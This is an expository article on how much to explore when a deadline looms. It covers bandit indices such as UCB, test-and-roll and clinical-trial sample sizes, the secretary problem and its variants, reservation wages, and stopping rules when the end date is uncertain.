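Many widely used bandit algorithms give each arm an exploration bonus without taking the deadline into account. The best known is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In each round the player chooses the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 log *t*/*N*),

where *t* is the number of the current round and *N* is the number of times the player has chosen that arm. The sum is an optimistic estimate of how good the arm could be. Playing an arm shrinks its bonus, and leaving it alone lets the bonus grow with log *t*, so the player eventually tries every arm again.

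Russo proved that, for normally distributed payoffs, the discounted Gittins index approaches an upper confidence bound as the discount factor *γ* approaches 1. If *γ* is 0.99, for instance, the player is 99% sure that the arm's true average lies below this bound. Kaufmann describes a similar link between the Gittins index and UCB for a finite horizon of *T* rounds. When many rounds remain, the index is close to that of a refined version of UCB that replaces log *t* with log((*T* − *t*)/*N*). The bonus then depends on the ratio of remaining rounds to *N*, the number of times the player has already tried the arm.

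To see the difference for a single arm, suppose a run lasts 1,000 rounds, payoffs have a noise variance of 1, and the player has tried the arm ten times and then left it alone. The figures for the finite-horizon index use Lattimore's approximation, except in the last round, where the bonus is exactly zero.

| Round | UCB bonus | Finite-horizon index bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
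| 900 | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 0 |

With UCB, the player is more willing to retry this arm in the last round than in any earlier one, even though nothing learned then can help. Russo warns that such rules can lead to wasteful exploration when rewards are noisy relative to the length of the run, because the player has too few rounds left to make up for the rewards lost while learning.

Accounting for the horizon helps in simulations. Lattimore tested the finite-horizon index rule over 1,000 and 10,000 rounds with two, five and ten arms. Its regret was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling, neither of which accounts for the horizon. Thompson sampling, based on Thompson's 1933 paper, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one. Kaufmann compared similar rules over 1,000 rounds with two arms that each gave either a success or a failure. The finite-horizon index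 rule did clearly better than the others when the success rates were 5% and 15%, and was at least competitive when they were 75% and 80%.

Not all of this advantage comes from the deadline. In the example above, the UCB bonus is already about 40% larger than the index bonus in round 100, with 900 rounds left. Jacko also found that UCB did best on good-or-bad arms when he replaced the 2 in the formula with about 0.18, which cuts the bonus by 70% in every round. Standard UCB therefore explores too much throughout a run of moderate length, including at the end. However, Lattimore attributes part of the gain to the index bonus vanishing near the horizon.

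Because UCB ignores the deadline, a player can use it without knowing when play will stop. To calculate the finite-horizon index, the player must know the horizon. For normally distributed payoffs, this index grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, so a player who assumed a very long horizon to be safe would explore too much.

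## How much exploration is best for a horizon of a given length?

The finite-horizon index helps a player decide which arm to try next, but someone planning a trial or a marketing test usually has to decide in advance how much of the whole run to spend on learning. This can be measured as an amount, the number of rounds spent exploring, or as a share, that number divided by the horizon. A shorter horizon lowers the best amount but often raises the best share. In the example worked out below, someone with 10,000 rounds should spend about 100 of them (1%) on testing, while someone with ten rounds should spend two (20%).

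### Testing once and then choosing

In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2019) studied a marketer with two versions of an email or web page and a population of *N* customers. The marketer shows each version to *n* customers picked at random, then shows the remaining *N* − 2*n* the version that did better. This is a bandit problem in which the marketer can change the allocation only once.

Customers who see the same version respond differently, and this noise has a standard deviation of *s*. The versions also differ in their true average response. The marketer's prior for each average is the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of *σ*, so neither version looks better beforehand.

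During the test, the marketer earns the same on average as by picking versions at random. The benefit comes afterwards, when each remaining customer brings an expected gain over random choice of

(*σ*/√π) × √(*n*/(*n* + *s*²/*σ*²)).

The first factor, *σ*/√π, is what the marketer would gain per customer by knowing for certain which version was better. The second lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of that gain the test secures. A bigger test moves this fraction closer to 1 but leaves fewer customers to benefit. Multiplying the expression by *N* − 2*n* and finding the maximum gives the best number of customers per version:

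*n* = √((*N*/4)(*s*/*σ*)² + (¾(*s*/*σ*)²)²) − ¾(*s*/*σ*)².

The ratio *s*/*σ* is the noise in one response relative to the differences the marketer hopes to find. Only the first term under the root contains the horizon. When the population is large, that term dominates and *n* is close to (*s*/2*σ*)√*N*. Together, the two terms with ¾ make the test smaller, and they matter most when the population is small or the noise is large.

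If the noise equals the prior spread, *s*/*σ* is 1 and the formula becomes √(*N*/4 + 9/16) − 3/4. For ten customers this is √3.0625 − 0.75, which is exactly 1. The table gives the results for this case and for noise ten times as large. Anyone running a real test would have to round them to whole customers.

| Population *N* | Noise *s*/*σ* | Best *n* per version | Share of population tested | Share of possible gain secured |
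|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 57% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.3 | 8.6% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 49 | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 33% | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 30% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 431 | 8.6% | 82% |

The best plan can use a large share of the population for testing even when learning is worth little. With ten customers and heavy noise, it tests on a third of the population and gains only 9% of what the marketer would gain by knowing the better version from the start.

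Real data can be noisier still. From 2,101 past website tests, Feit and Berman estimated a noise of 0.466 and a prior spread of 0.03, so *s*/*σ* is about 15.5. For a page with 100,000 expected visitors, the best test shows each version to 2,284 people, so the two versions together use 4.6% of the visitors. They also reproduce a setup screen from an email tool, which tests two subject lines on 8,910 addresses each from a list of 59,404. That is 30% of the list, which would be the best share only if *s*/*σ* were about 230. At the website ratio, the best test would use about 1,720 addresses per subject line.

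### Why the share stays below one third

At the best test size, 4*n*² + 6*n*(*s*/*σ*)² equals *N*(*s*/*σ*)². Rearranging this gives the share of the population in the test:

2*n*/*N* = 1/(3 + 2*nσ*²/*s*²).

The second term in the denominator is positive, so the share is always below one third. It approaches one third when *n* is small compared with (*s*/*σ*)², which happens when the horizon is short or the noise is large.

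The limit is one third because, when the noise is heavy, the gain per remaining customer grows only roughly with √*n*. The total gain is then proportional to (*N* − 2*n*)√*n*, which is largest when *n* is *N*/6, or a third of the population across both versions. Beyond that point, a larger test still makes the choice more reliable, but the total gain falls because fewer customers remain to benefit.

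Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, reached the same limit without assuming a prior. They treated the difference between the two options as fixed but unknown and approximated the error in the test result by a bell curve. Under these assumptions, testing one third of the population gives lower regret than any larger test, whatever the difference and the noise. Splitting the population equally between the first option, the second option and the rollout therefore tests too many people, because two thirds of them are in the test.

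They illustrated this with data from a US job-training programme. Access to training raised earnings over 30 months by about $356 after costs, while individual earnings had a standard deviation of over $16,000. With this much noise, the best test includes 33% of a population of 1,000 and 29% of one of 20,000. In the smaller population, even the best test loses 43% of the possible gain from giving everyone the better option, while assigning everyone at random loses 50%.

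The limit applies to two options tested in equal groups. Kawato and Sakaguchi found that with three or more options, even slight differences in noise between the options remove the limit, and no test size is then worse than another in every case. Other problems have different limits. In the secretary problem, the best share of the horizon to spend looking is about 37% for any long horizon.

### Square roots and logarithms

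In Feit and Berman's model, the best amount of testing grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, because the two versions might be nearly tied. After *n* tests of each, the marketer can't reliably separate versions whose averages differ by less than about *s*/√*n*. The prior chance of a gap this small is proportional to 1/√*n*, and so is the loss per later customer if the marketer then chooses the worse version. The expected loss per later customer is therefore proportional to 1/*n*, and the loss for a population of *N* is proportional to *N*/*n*. The loss from the test itself is proportional to *n*, so the sum of the two is smallest when *n* is proportional to √*N*.

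If the difference between the versions stays the same as the population grows, the chance of choosing the wrong one falls exponentially with *n*, so a test proportional to log *N* is enough. Kawato and Sakaguchi calculated that when the difference is about 0.7 times the noise, the best test has 38 people in a population of 500 and 91 in a population of 20,000. The test is only 2.4 times as large for a population 40 times as large. Square-root growth would have made it more than six times as large.

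The same logarithm appears in a bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 for players who can switch arms in every round. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a short proof of a general version. For bell-curve payoffs with noise *s*, and an arm whose average is *Δ* below the best, the player must choose the worse arm at least about

2*s*² log *T*/*Δ*²

times on average in a long run of *T* rounds. The bound covers only strategies that work well whichever arm is best. Without this condition, a player who always chose the first arm would escape it whenever that arm happened to be the best one. The logarithm arises because early results may have been misleading, and a mistake that lasts for the whole run costs an amount proportional to *T*. The player must therefore reduce the chance of such a mistake to about 1/*T*. Each further try of the worse arm reduces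 it by a roughly constant factor, so the number of tries needed grows with log *T*.

If the gap is half the noise, the bound is about 8 log *T*, or 37 plays in 100 rounds and 74 in 10,000. The bound applies only to long runs, so for ten rounds the formula gives an impossible 18 plays. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz proved that in short runs, reasonable strategies choose all the arms about equally often, since the player can't yet tell them apart. With two arms whose averages differ by a tenth of the noise, the worse one gets at least a quarter of the plays in any run of up to 25 rounds. Many of these plays aren't strictly exploration, because the player may believe that the worse arm is better.

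Feynman's restaurant problem also leads to a square root. If qualities are evenly spread and a visitor uses the thresholds from Christian and colleagues, the visitor tries about √*N* places in *N* nights, or 3.2 in ten nights and 10 in 100. After *k* tries, the best place so far is typically about 1/*k* below the top of the scale. Settling for it loses about *N*/*k* over the stay, while the search loses an amount proportional to *k*, the same balance as in the marketing test. The square root depends on quality having a ceiling. In the power-law city of Christian and colleagues, which has no ceiling, the number of places tried grows roughly in proportion to the length of the stay and is about 40% of the number of nights on very long stays.

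| Amount | Horizon of 100 | Horizon of 10,000 | Assumption behind the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a test-and-roll test, with *s*/*σ* = 1 | 8.6 | 99 | The options may be nearly tied, and the tester chooses once |
| Restaurants tried, with evenly spread quality | 10 | 100 | There are always new options, and quality has a ceiling |
| Plays of a worse arm, with a gap of half the noise | 37 | 74 | The gap is fixed, and the player can switch every round |

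All three amounts grow more slowly than the horizon, so their share falls as the horizon lengthens and rises as it shortens.

A researcher who has more chances to revise the plan can begin with a smaller test. In *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis*, Cheng, Su and Berry (2003) studied trials that take place in stages, with a new decision after each. With two stages, the best size for the first stage grows with the square root of the number of patients. With three stages and one treatment whose success rate is already known, their calculations suggest that it grows only with the cube root.

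Deciding again after every result is better still. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, proved that exploring first and then committing is never the best method for two arms with bell-curve payoffs. When the player doesn't know the gap between the arms' average payoffs, a bound in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) implies that committing at least doubles the lowest achievable regret in very long runs. But the difference can be small in practice. In Feit and Berman's website example with 100,000 visitors, the best single test yields an expected 69,536 clicks, and Thompson sampling, which adjusts after every visitor, yields 69,672.

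### The number of future patients

The horizon of a clinical trial, which statisticians call the patient horizon, is the number of patients in the trial plus the number treated afterwards. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* illustrates its importance with two extreme cases. If doctors put every present and future patient into a trial with two equal groups, half of them get the worse treatment. If doctors run no trial and guess, each patient also has an even chance of getting the worse treatment. The best trial size lies between these extremes and depends on the total number of patients.

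*Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) extended Cheng, Su and Berry's square-root result to many other kinds of outcome. In one example, taken from the earlier paper, a standard treatment works half the time, and doctors have the same prior for a new treatment as the visitor had for the untested restaurant. With 100 patients in all, doctors should try the new treatment on nine and then give the remaining 91 whichever treatment looks better. For larger populations of *N* patients, the best trial size in this example is approximately √*N*, or about 100 for a population of 10,000.

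A larger example is a trial of a vaccine for Navajo children against Hib, a bacterial infection. About 5,400 Navajo children are born each year, so a 20-year horizon covers 108,000 children. Using priors from an earlier analysis of the trial, Stallard and colleagues calculated that the best trial would give 3,162 children the vaccine and 1,585 a placebo, a total of 4.4% of the children in the horizon. If researchers expected a better vaccine to replace this one after five years, the horizon would be a quarter as long. By the square-root rule, the best trial would then be about half as large but include about twice the share of the children.

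Conventional trials and marketing tests don't make this adjustment. Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to detect a difference of size *d* with fixed risks of a false positive and a false negative. The standard formula sets the number of people per group at a constant times *s*²/*d*², which doesn't depend on the size of the population. For the website with 100,000 visitors, Feit and Berman found that a standard test to detect a 2% improvement needs 18,468 people per version, or 37% of all visitors across both versions. This is above the one-third limit, so a smaller test would be better whatever the true difference. The standard test picks the worse page only 3.6% of the time, compared with 10% for their own much smaller test, but it leads to 476 fewer clicks. The smaller test's extra mistakes occur mostly when the two pages are nearly equal, so they lose few clicks. In an advertising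 example with a population of one million, the standard formula requires nearly 4.8 million people per group, while the most profitable test needs 11,391.

Their argument assumes that switching costs nothing and that a false positive does no special harm. Feit and Berman accept that clinical trials may need a different approach. In an example with 5,000 patients, Stallard and colleagues found that a trial of about 100 was best. It would almost never miss a highly effective treatment, but it would have a 39% chance of recommending one that only breaks even. Regulators usually want this risk to be 5% or less, and according to *Bayesian Approaches for Confirmatory Trials in Rare Diseases*, they generally don't support relaxing it even when patients are scarce. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* argues for letting both the sample size and the accepted false-positive risk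 depend on the size of the population.

Stallard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have very rarely used such designs, but *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations* reports that late-stage trials are smaller for the rarest diseases than for less rare ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the finding is weak evidence that researchers are considering the patient horizon, because patients with the rarest diseases are also the hardest to recruit.

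## What does the secretary problem say about when to stop looking?

In clinical trials and marketing tests, it is usually best to test a larger share of people when the horizon is shorter. In the secretary problem, the best share of applicants to look at before being ready to hire stays close to 37%, whether there are 100 applicants or a million. An interviewer who expects half as many applicants should therefore look at about half as many first.

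Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, sets out the conditions of the secretary problem. There is one job, and the interviewer knows the number of applicants, *n*. Every order of arrival is equally likely. The interviewer can rank everyone seen so far, without ties, and must decide from those ranks alone. The interviewer cannot call back a rejected applicant, and succeeds only by hiring the best of all *n*. Freeman (1983), in *The Secretary Problem and Its Extensions*, adds that an interviewer who reaches the last applicant must accept them.

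Mathematicians passed the secretary problem around in the 1950s, and it first appeared in print in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in February 1960. Gardner presented it as a game in which a player turns over slips of paper one at a time and tries to stop at the largest number.

### Why the best rule is to skip some applicants and then choose

An applicant is worth hiring only if they are a record, meaning better than everyone before them, since otherwise they can't be the best overall. A record in position *j* is the best of all *n* with probability *j*/*n*. This is the chance that the best applicant is among the first *j*, so it rises with every interview.

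The chance of succeeding by continuing, however, never rises. As the lecture notes *Optimal Stopping* point out, any plan open to the interviewer after the next applicant is also open now, because they can let the next applicant go. So if a record is worth hiring in one position, a record in any later position is too. The best rule is therefore to skip a fixed number of applicants, *r* − 1, and then hire the next record.

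To find how often this works, suppose the best applicant is in position *j*, which has a chance of 1/*n* for every position. If *j* is less than *r*, the interviewer has skipped the best applicant and can't succeed. Otherwise, they succeed if they haven't already hired someone else. That requires the best of the first *j* − 1 applicants to be among the *r* − 1 they skipped, which has a chance of (*r* − 1)/(*j* − 1). Adding up all positions from *r* to *n* gives a success probability of

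((*r* − 1)/*n*) × (1/(*r* − 1) + 1/*r* + … + 1/(*n* − 1)).

With five applicants, skipping the first two gives a probability of 2/5 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 0.433, of choosing the best applicant. Skipping one gives 0.417 and skipping three gives 0.350, so skipping two is optimal.

| Applicants | Best number to skip | Chance of hiring the best | Chance when picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.433 | 0.200 |
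| 10 | 3 | 0.399 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 37 | 0.371 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 0.368 | 0.001 |

For large *n*, the sum in the formula is close to the natural logarithm of *n*/(*r* − 1). If *x* is the share of applicants skipped, the chance of success is then −*x* log *x*. This is highest where its slope, −log *x* − 1, is zero, which happens at *x* = 1/*e*, or about 0.368. At that point −log *x* equals 1, so the chance of success is also 1/*e*.

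The interviewer can use a similar calculation for each decision. Hiring a record in position *j* succeeds with probability *j*/*n*. Passing them over and hiring the next record succeeds with probability *j*/*n* times the sum 1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1). The interviewer should therefore hire the first record for which this sum is 1 or less. According to Ferguson, Dynkin showed in 1963 that the problem is monotone, so comparing each record only with the next one gives the optimal rule. Freeman notes that the comparison has to be with the next record, because looking only one applicant ahead gives a worse rule.

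Suppose the 20th applicant is a record. If ten applicants remain, the sum in this test is 0.41 and the interviewer should hire. If 80 remain, it is 1.63 and they should keep looking. The interviewer has seen the same 20 people in both cases, so the decision changes only because of how many are still to come. They should hire if 33 or fewer remain.

Missing the best cut-off by a moderate amount lowers the chance of success only slightly. With many applicants, skipping either the first quarter or the first half still succeeds about 35% of the time. American Scientist's *Knowing When to Stop* gives a quick argument for why skipping half works fairly well. About one time in four, the second-best applicant falls in the first half and the best in the second, so the interviewer is certain to choose the best.

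Even the best rule fails more often than it succeeds. With 100 applicants, there is a 37% chance that the best one is among those skipped, in which case the interviewer sees everyone and has to take the last. There is another 26% chance that they hire someone who is only the best so far, before the best applicant arrives. On average they interview 74 people.

### Learning the standard and then searching

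Unlike a bandit player, the interviewer in the secretary problem gets only information from an interview, not a reward, and can't return to an applicant after rejecting them. Rejecting the first of 100 applicants rules out success only if that applicant was the best, which has a 1% chance of being true. Rejecting the 30th applicant when they are the best so far is a much larger sacrifice, because they have a 30% chance of being the best overall.

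In this problem, exploring means interviewing the first 37 applicants to learn how good a strong applicant is. That knowledge is useful only for judging the other 63, among whom the interviewer looks for someone better than the best of the first 37.

An interviewer does much better if they know how quality varies among applicants and can see each person's exact quality. Ferguson reports a 1966 result by Gilbert and Mosteller that the best rule then succeeds at least 58% of the time, compared with about 37% when the interviewer sees only ranks.

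### When the values are known

In most real searches, a good option is worth something even if it isn't the best. The mathematician Arthur Cayley posed a problem of this kind in 1875. A player draws up to a fixed number of lottery tickets and receives the value of the last one drawn. For four tickets worth £1, £2, £3 and £4, Cayley used backward induction to show that the player's best average payoff is £2.50 with one draw allowed, £3.17 with two, and £3.54 with three.

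Leo Moser simplified the problem in 1956. In his version, each option's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The searcher sees each value exactly and cannot return to an option they have rejected. They want the value of the option they choose to be as high as possible on average, and must take the last option if they reach it.

Let *v*(*n*) be the average value obtained under the best rule when *n* options are still to come. With one option left, the searcher has to take it, so *v*(1) = 1/2. With *n* + 1 left, the searcher looks at the next one and can either accept it or continue, which is worth *v*(*n*). They should accept anything above *v*(*n*). The option falls below this threshold with probability *v*(*n*), and the searcher then continues. It is above the threshold with probability 1 − *v*(*n*), and its average value is then (1 + *v*(*n*))/2. Therefore

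*v*(*n* + 1) = *v*(*n*)² + (1 − *v*(*n*))(1 + *v*(*n*))/2 = (1 + *v*(*n*)²)/2.

Starting from 0.500, this gives 0.625, 0.695, 0.742 and 0.775. Someone with five options should accept the first only if it is above 0.742, the second above 0.695, the third above 0.625 and the fourth above 0.500. They will get 0.775 on average. As in Feynman's restaurant problem, the searcher knows the spread of values from the start, so the threshold falls only because fewer options remain.

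*Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) gives bounds showing that *v*(*n*) is about 2/*n* below the top of the scale when *n* is large. With 100 options left, the threshold is 0.981. In Feynman's problem, it is only 0.91 with 100 nights left, because trying another restaurant usually means a worse dinner that night, whereas looking at another option in this problem only means giving up the current one.

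In long runs, the searcher stops on average after a third of the options, and three-quarters of searchers have stopped by halfway. Under the 37% rule, only about a quarter have stopped by then. The goals differ, but this searcher also knows the spread of values and so doesn't need to use part of the run to learn a standard.

Both problems call for looking at a fixed share of a long run, whereas the best number of tests or restaurant visits in the earlier examples grows with the square root of the horizon. The difference arises because the interviewer and Moser's searcher receive one reward at the end, and its size doesn't depend on when they stop. If each round of looking also uses up a round of reward, a long search gives up many rounds of reward, and the best length no longer grows in proportion to the horizon.

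### The falling reservation wage

Economists use a version of Moser's problem to describe job search. The threshold is the *reservation wage*, the lowest wage an unemployed person will accept. The reservation wage falls when the search has a fixed end and stays constant when it has no end, which Cox and Oaxaca (1992) describe in *Direct Tests of the Reservation Wage Property* as the main difference between the two kinds of search.

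In their model, an accepted wage is paid in every round until the end, so a job found earlier is worth more. Suppose one offer arrives each round, wages are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the searcher has no income while looking. With two rounds left, accepting a wage *w* earns 2*w*. Rejecting it leaves one round at an average wage of 1/2, so the searcher should accept anything above 1/4. The best plan with two rounds left is worth 1.0625 on average. With three rounds left, the searcher should therefore accept if 3*w* is more than 1.0625, so the reservation wage is 0.354.

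| Rounds left, including this one | Threshold if the value is paid once | Reservation wage if the wage is paid every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.422 |
| 5 | 0.742 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.775 | 0.509 |

The reservation wage is lower than Moser's threshold because a searcher who waits loses a round of pay. It also falls as the deadline approaches, because the searcher can expect fewer offers and a better wage would last for fewer rounds. With 100 rounds to go, a searcher following the best plan accepts a job after about seven offers on average, compared with about 33 when the value is paid once. When the wage is paid every round, the length of the search grows roughly with the square root of the horizon.

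If the search has no end, something else has to discourage the searcher from waiting for ever. Another chapter of Ferguson's textbook, *Applications. Markov Models*, charges a fixed cost *c* for each offer. The threshold *V* is then the value at which the expected gain from one more look equals its cost. For evenly spread values, a new offer beats *V* with probability 1 − *V*, by (1 − *V*)/2 on average, so (1 − *V*)²/2 = *c* and

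*V* = 1 − √(2*c*).

If each look costs 0.02, the threshold is 0.80 however long the search has lasted. A searcher who rejects an offer faces the same problem as before, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the remaining horizon is no shorter.

A constant threshold also makes recall worthless, because an offer that was too low yesterday is still too low today. With a fixed end, the threshold falls, so an offer that was too low last month may now be good enough, and being able to return to it is valuable.

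Real job searches rarely have a fixed end date, but unemployment benefits often do. Davis and Krolikowski (2024) found that reservation wages fall faster among people whose benefits run out sooner. This fits the theory, although people can lower their standards for other reasons.

### Where the 37% rule no longer applies

The astronomer Johannes Kepler lost his first wife in 1611 and spent nearly two years considering eleven women as a possible second. Ferguson notes that he married the fifth. With eleven applicants, the fifth is also the earliest that the secretary problem's solution allows an interviewer to choose, but Kepler didn't follow that rule. After meeting the fifth woman, he let his friends persuade him to propose to the fourth, who turned him down because he had waited too long. He settled on the fifth only after meeting all eleven. He thought he could return to earlier candidates,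 and he was evidently willing to marry someone other than his first choice.

Changes like these can move the cut-off a long way. The figures below are for long runs.

| Change to the problem | Share to skip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Hires the best 37% of the time |
| Each earlier applicant has an even chance of still being available | 61% | Hires the best 61% of the time |
| Each offer has an even chance of being refused, with no recall | 25% | Hires the best 25% of the time |
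| Hiring the second best also counts as success | 35% | Succeeds 57% of the time |
| The aim is the best average rank | 26% | Average rank of 3.9 |
| The reward is the time spent with the best applicant so far | 14% | Has the best so far for 27% of the run |

Recall, the option of going back to an earlier applicant, makes it worth looking for longer. Suppose going back succeeds with probability *p*. If the best applicant was among the share *x* that the interviewer skipped, no later applicant will be better, and the interviewer can try to go back at the end. This adds *px* to the chance of success, making it −*x* log *x* + *px*. The best share to skip becomes *e*^(*p* − 1), which is also the chance of success. When *p* is 1, the interviewer should see everyone and then hire the best. But Freeman reports that recall gives no advantage in long runs of interviews if the chance of getting an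 applicant back shrinks by a constant factor with each further interview.

It is usually worth choosing sooner when hiring someone other than the best applicant still has some value. Suppose the interviewer wants the best average rank, where 1 is the top applicant. An applicant who is the best so far after a share *x* of the run has an expected final rank of about 1/*x*. The best plan achieves an average rank of about 3.87, so the interviewer should start hiring such applicants when 1/*x* falls to that number, which is 26% of the way through. Later they should also accept the second best so far, then the third best, and so on. With 100 applicants, the 37% rule produces an average rank of about 20, mainly because the interviewer so often ends up with whoever comes last.

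Bearden (2006), in *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs*, changed only the reward. The interviewer still learns only whether each applicant is a record, but receives the value of the person hired, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1. If they skip *k* applicants, they get on average

1 − 1/(2(*k* + 1)) − *k*/(2*n*).

The term with *k* + 1 is the loss from setting too low a standard, which shrinks as the interviewer skips more people. The last term is the loss from being stuck with the final applicant, which grows. Their sum is smallest when *k* + 1 is about √*n*. With 100 applicants, the interviewer should skip nine, which gives an average value of 0.905, compared with 0.80 for skipping 37. Skipping nine finds the best applicant only 22% of the time, but the interviewer loses less when they miss. The best number to skip now scales with the square root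 of the horizon, so it no longer shrinks in proportion to the horizon.

In some stopping problems, the number of options hardly affects when to stop. *Optimal Stopping* describes a driver who wants to park as close as possible to a theatre but can't turn back or see a space before reaching it. If each space has a 90% chance of being taken, the driver should ignore every space until six places before the theatre and then take the first free one, whether the street has 50 spaces or 5,000.

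When the chosen object can earn a reward in every round, a longer search leaves fewer rounds in which to earn it. Ferguson, Hardwick and Tamaki (1991), in *Maximizing the duration of owning a relatively best object*, studied a searcher who earns a point in each round for as long as the object they chose is the best seen so far. If the searcher can't go back to earlier objects, they should skip the first 1/*e*², or 13.5%. That share rises to 20.4% if they earn points only when the object also turns out to be the best of all. If the searcher can go back, and earns points for holding the best so far, they should look at 37% of the objects and immediately take the best of them. The classic secretary problem has the same 37%, but there the searcher skips those objects and waits for a better one.

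The 37% rule is a poor guide to choosing restaurants, because a diner can return to an earlier place, benefits even from a place that isn't the best, and collects a reward every night. On a stay of 100 nights in Feynman's city, a visitor who tried 37 places and then kept returning to the best of them would collect about 80 points on average, compared with more than 90 under the optimal thresholds.

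## What if the date of the deadline is unknown?

In the secretary problem and in Feynman's restaurant problem, people know how many choices they have left. In practice, a visitor may have to go home at short notice, and an employer may not know how many people will apply. The best amount of exploration then depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance that the process ends in the next round, given that it has not ended yet. If the hazard rate rises over time, exploration should fall, though more slowly than before a known deadline. If it stays constant, the passage of time is no reason to explore less. If it drops, someone who has stopped exploring may have reason to start again.

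### A constant hazard rate

Suppose that after every dinner the visitor has a 10% chance of having to leave and a 90% chance of staying another night. Tonight's dinner is certain, tomorrow's takes place with probability 0.9, the one after that with probability 0.81, and so on. If the visitor plans dinners of quality *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and so on, the expected total is

*q*₁ + 0.9*q*₂ + 0.81*q*₃ + …

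A visitor with a 10% chance of leaving after each dinner would calculate the same expected total as someone who was sure of staying forever but valued each dinner at 90% of the one before. A constant hazard rate is therefore equivalent to geometric discounting, as long as the visitor's choices don't affect when the stay ends. Gittins's theorem then applies to noisy arms, and an arm's index changes only when the visitor learns something about that arm.

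The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the visitor expects ten more dinners, including tonight's. A visitor still in town a week later again expects ten more.

In Feynman's problem, each extra night adds a fixed amount to the value of settling and to the value of trying one more place, so the expected number of nights left can replace the known number in the threshold formula, √*n*/(√*n* + 1). With an expected ten nights left, the threshold is 0.76. If the hazard rate is constant, that expectation never changes, so the threshold stays at 0.76 and a favourite of 0.70 is still not good enough on the fiftieth night. The visitor will probably stop exploring at some point, but only after finding a good enough restaurant. Each new one has a 24% chance of beating the threshold, so the search takes about four tries on average if the stay lasts long enough. Christian and colleagues mention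 a similar search game, studied by Wilson and colleagues, in which a fixed chance of ending after each decision also makes the best threshold constant.

A higher hazard rate lowers the threshold from the start. If the chance of leaving after each dinner is *h*, the visitor expects 1/*h* dinners and the threshold is 1/(1 + √*h*). It is 0.91 when *h* is 1%, 0.76 when it is 10% and 0.59 when it is 50%. A visitor who learns that *h* has gone up should become less choosy at once, even though the departure date is still unknown.

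### A rising hazard rate

A known deadline is an extreme case of a rising hazard rate, because the chance of leaving is zero until the last night and then jumps to 100%. The rate rises more gradually if the visitor knows only that the stay will last 1 to 19 nights, with each length equally likely. A visitor who is still there has a 1 in 19 chance of leaving after the first night, 1 in 10 after the tenth and 1 in 2 after the eighteenth.

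The table compares three visitors who all expect ten nights when they arrive.

| Length of the stay | Threshold on night 1 | Threshold on night 6 | Threshold on night 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 nights | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Any length from 1 to 19 nights, equally likely | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| A 10% chance of leaving after each night | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Uncertainty about the length of the stay makes no difference to the threshold on the first night. By the tenth night, a visitor with a known deadline should accept any above-average restaurant. The visitor in the second row still expects five or six more dinners at that point, and so should accept only a restaurant with a quality of at least 0.70.

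### When lasting longer makes a long future likelier

Suppose that the stay will last either two nights or 20, with equal probability, and that the restaurant from the first night has a quality of 0.80. On the second night, the visitor has either one dinner left or 19, an average of ten. Returning to the first restaurant every night gives an expected total quality of 10 × 0.80 = 8.0. Trying one new place and then returning to the better of the two gives 0.5 + 9 × 0.82 = 7.88, where 0.82 is the average quality of the better one. The visitor should therefore return to the first restaurant.

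If the visitor is still in town on the third night, the stay must be the long one, so 18 dinners remain. Settling is now worth 18 × 0.80 = 14.40, and trying one new place is worth 0.5 + 17 × 0.82 = 14.44. The visitor should explore again, although they have learned nothing about the restaurants since the night before. The expected number of dinners left has risen from 10 to 18, which raises the threshold from 0.76 to 0.81.

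The gain in this example is tiny because 0.80 is so close to the new threshold. But the chance to explore later changes the decision on the second night. Besides trying a new place or settling for good, the visitor can eat at the favourite tonight and explore tomorrow if the stay turns out to be long. Backward induction shows that this is the best plan for any favourite between about 0.69 and 0.81. With a favourite of 0.72, trying a new place on the second night beats settling for good, by 7.33 to 7.20, but waiting a night is better than either. The visitor has an even chance of leaving before using anything they learn on the second night, while by the third night they know that they can use what they learn. Putting the average length of the stay into Feynman's formula gives the wrong answer here because it does not account for what the visitor will soon learn about the deadline.

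The hazard rate can also fall when the true risk never changes. Suppose the chance of leaving after each dinner is always 50% or always 5%, and the visitor at first considers the two equally likely. On the first night, they expect to have 11 dinners, including that night's. If they are still there on the second night, the lower risk has become more plausible, and they expect 13.8 more dinners, again including that night's. By the fifth night, they expect 18.7 more.

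### When stopping is final

In *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, Berry and Fristedt (1979) studied a player who chooses between an arm with a known success rate and an arm with an unknown one, when the value of a success can vary by round. They showed that if the sequence of values is what they call *regular*, a player following the best strategy who has chosen the known arm once should choose it in every later round, and so never return to exploring. Their result covers both a fixed horizon and geometric discounting, the case Bellman solved in 1956.

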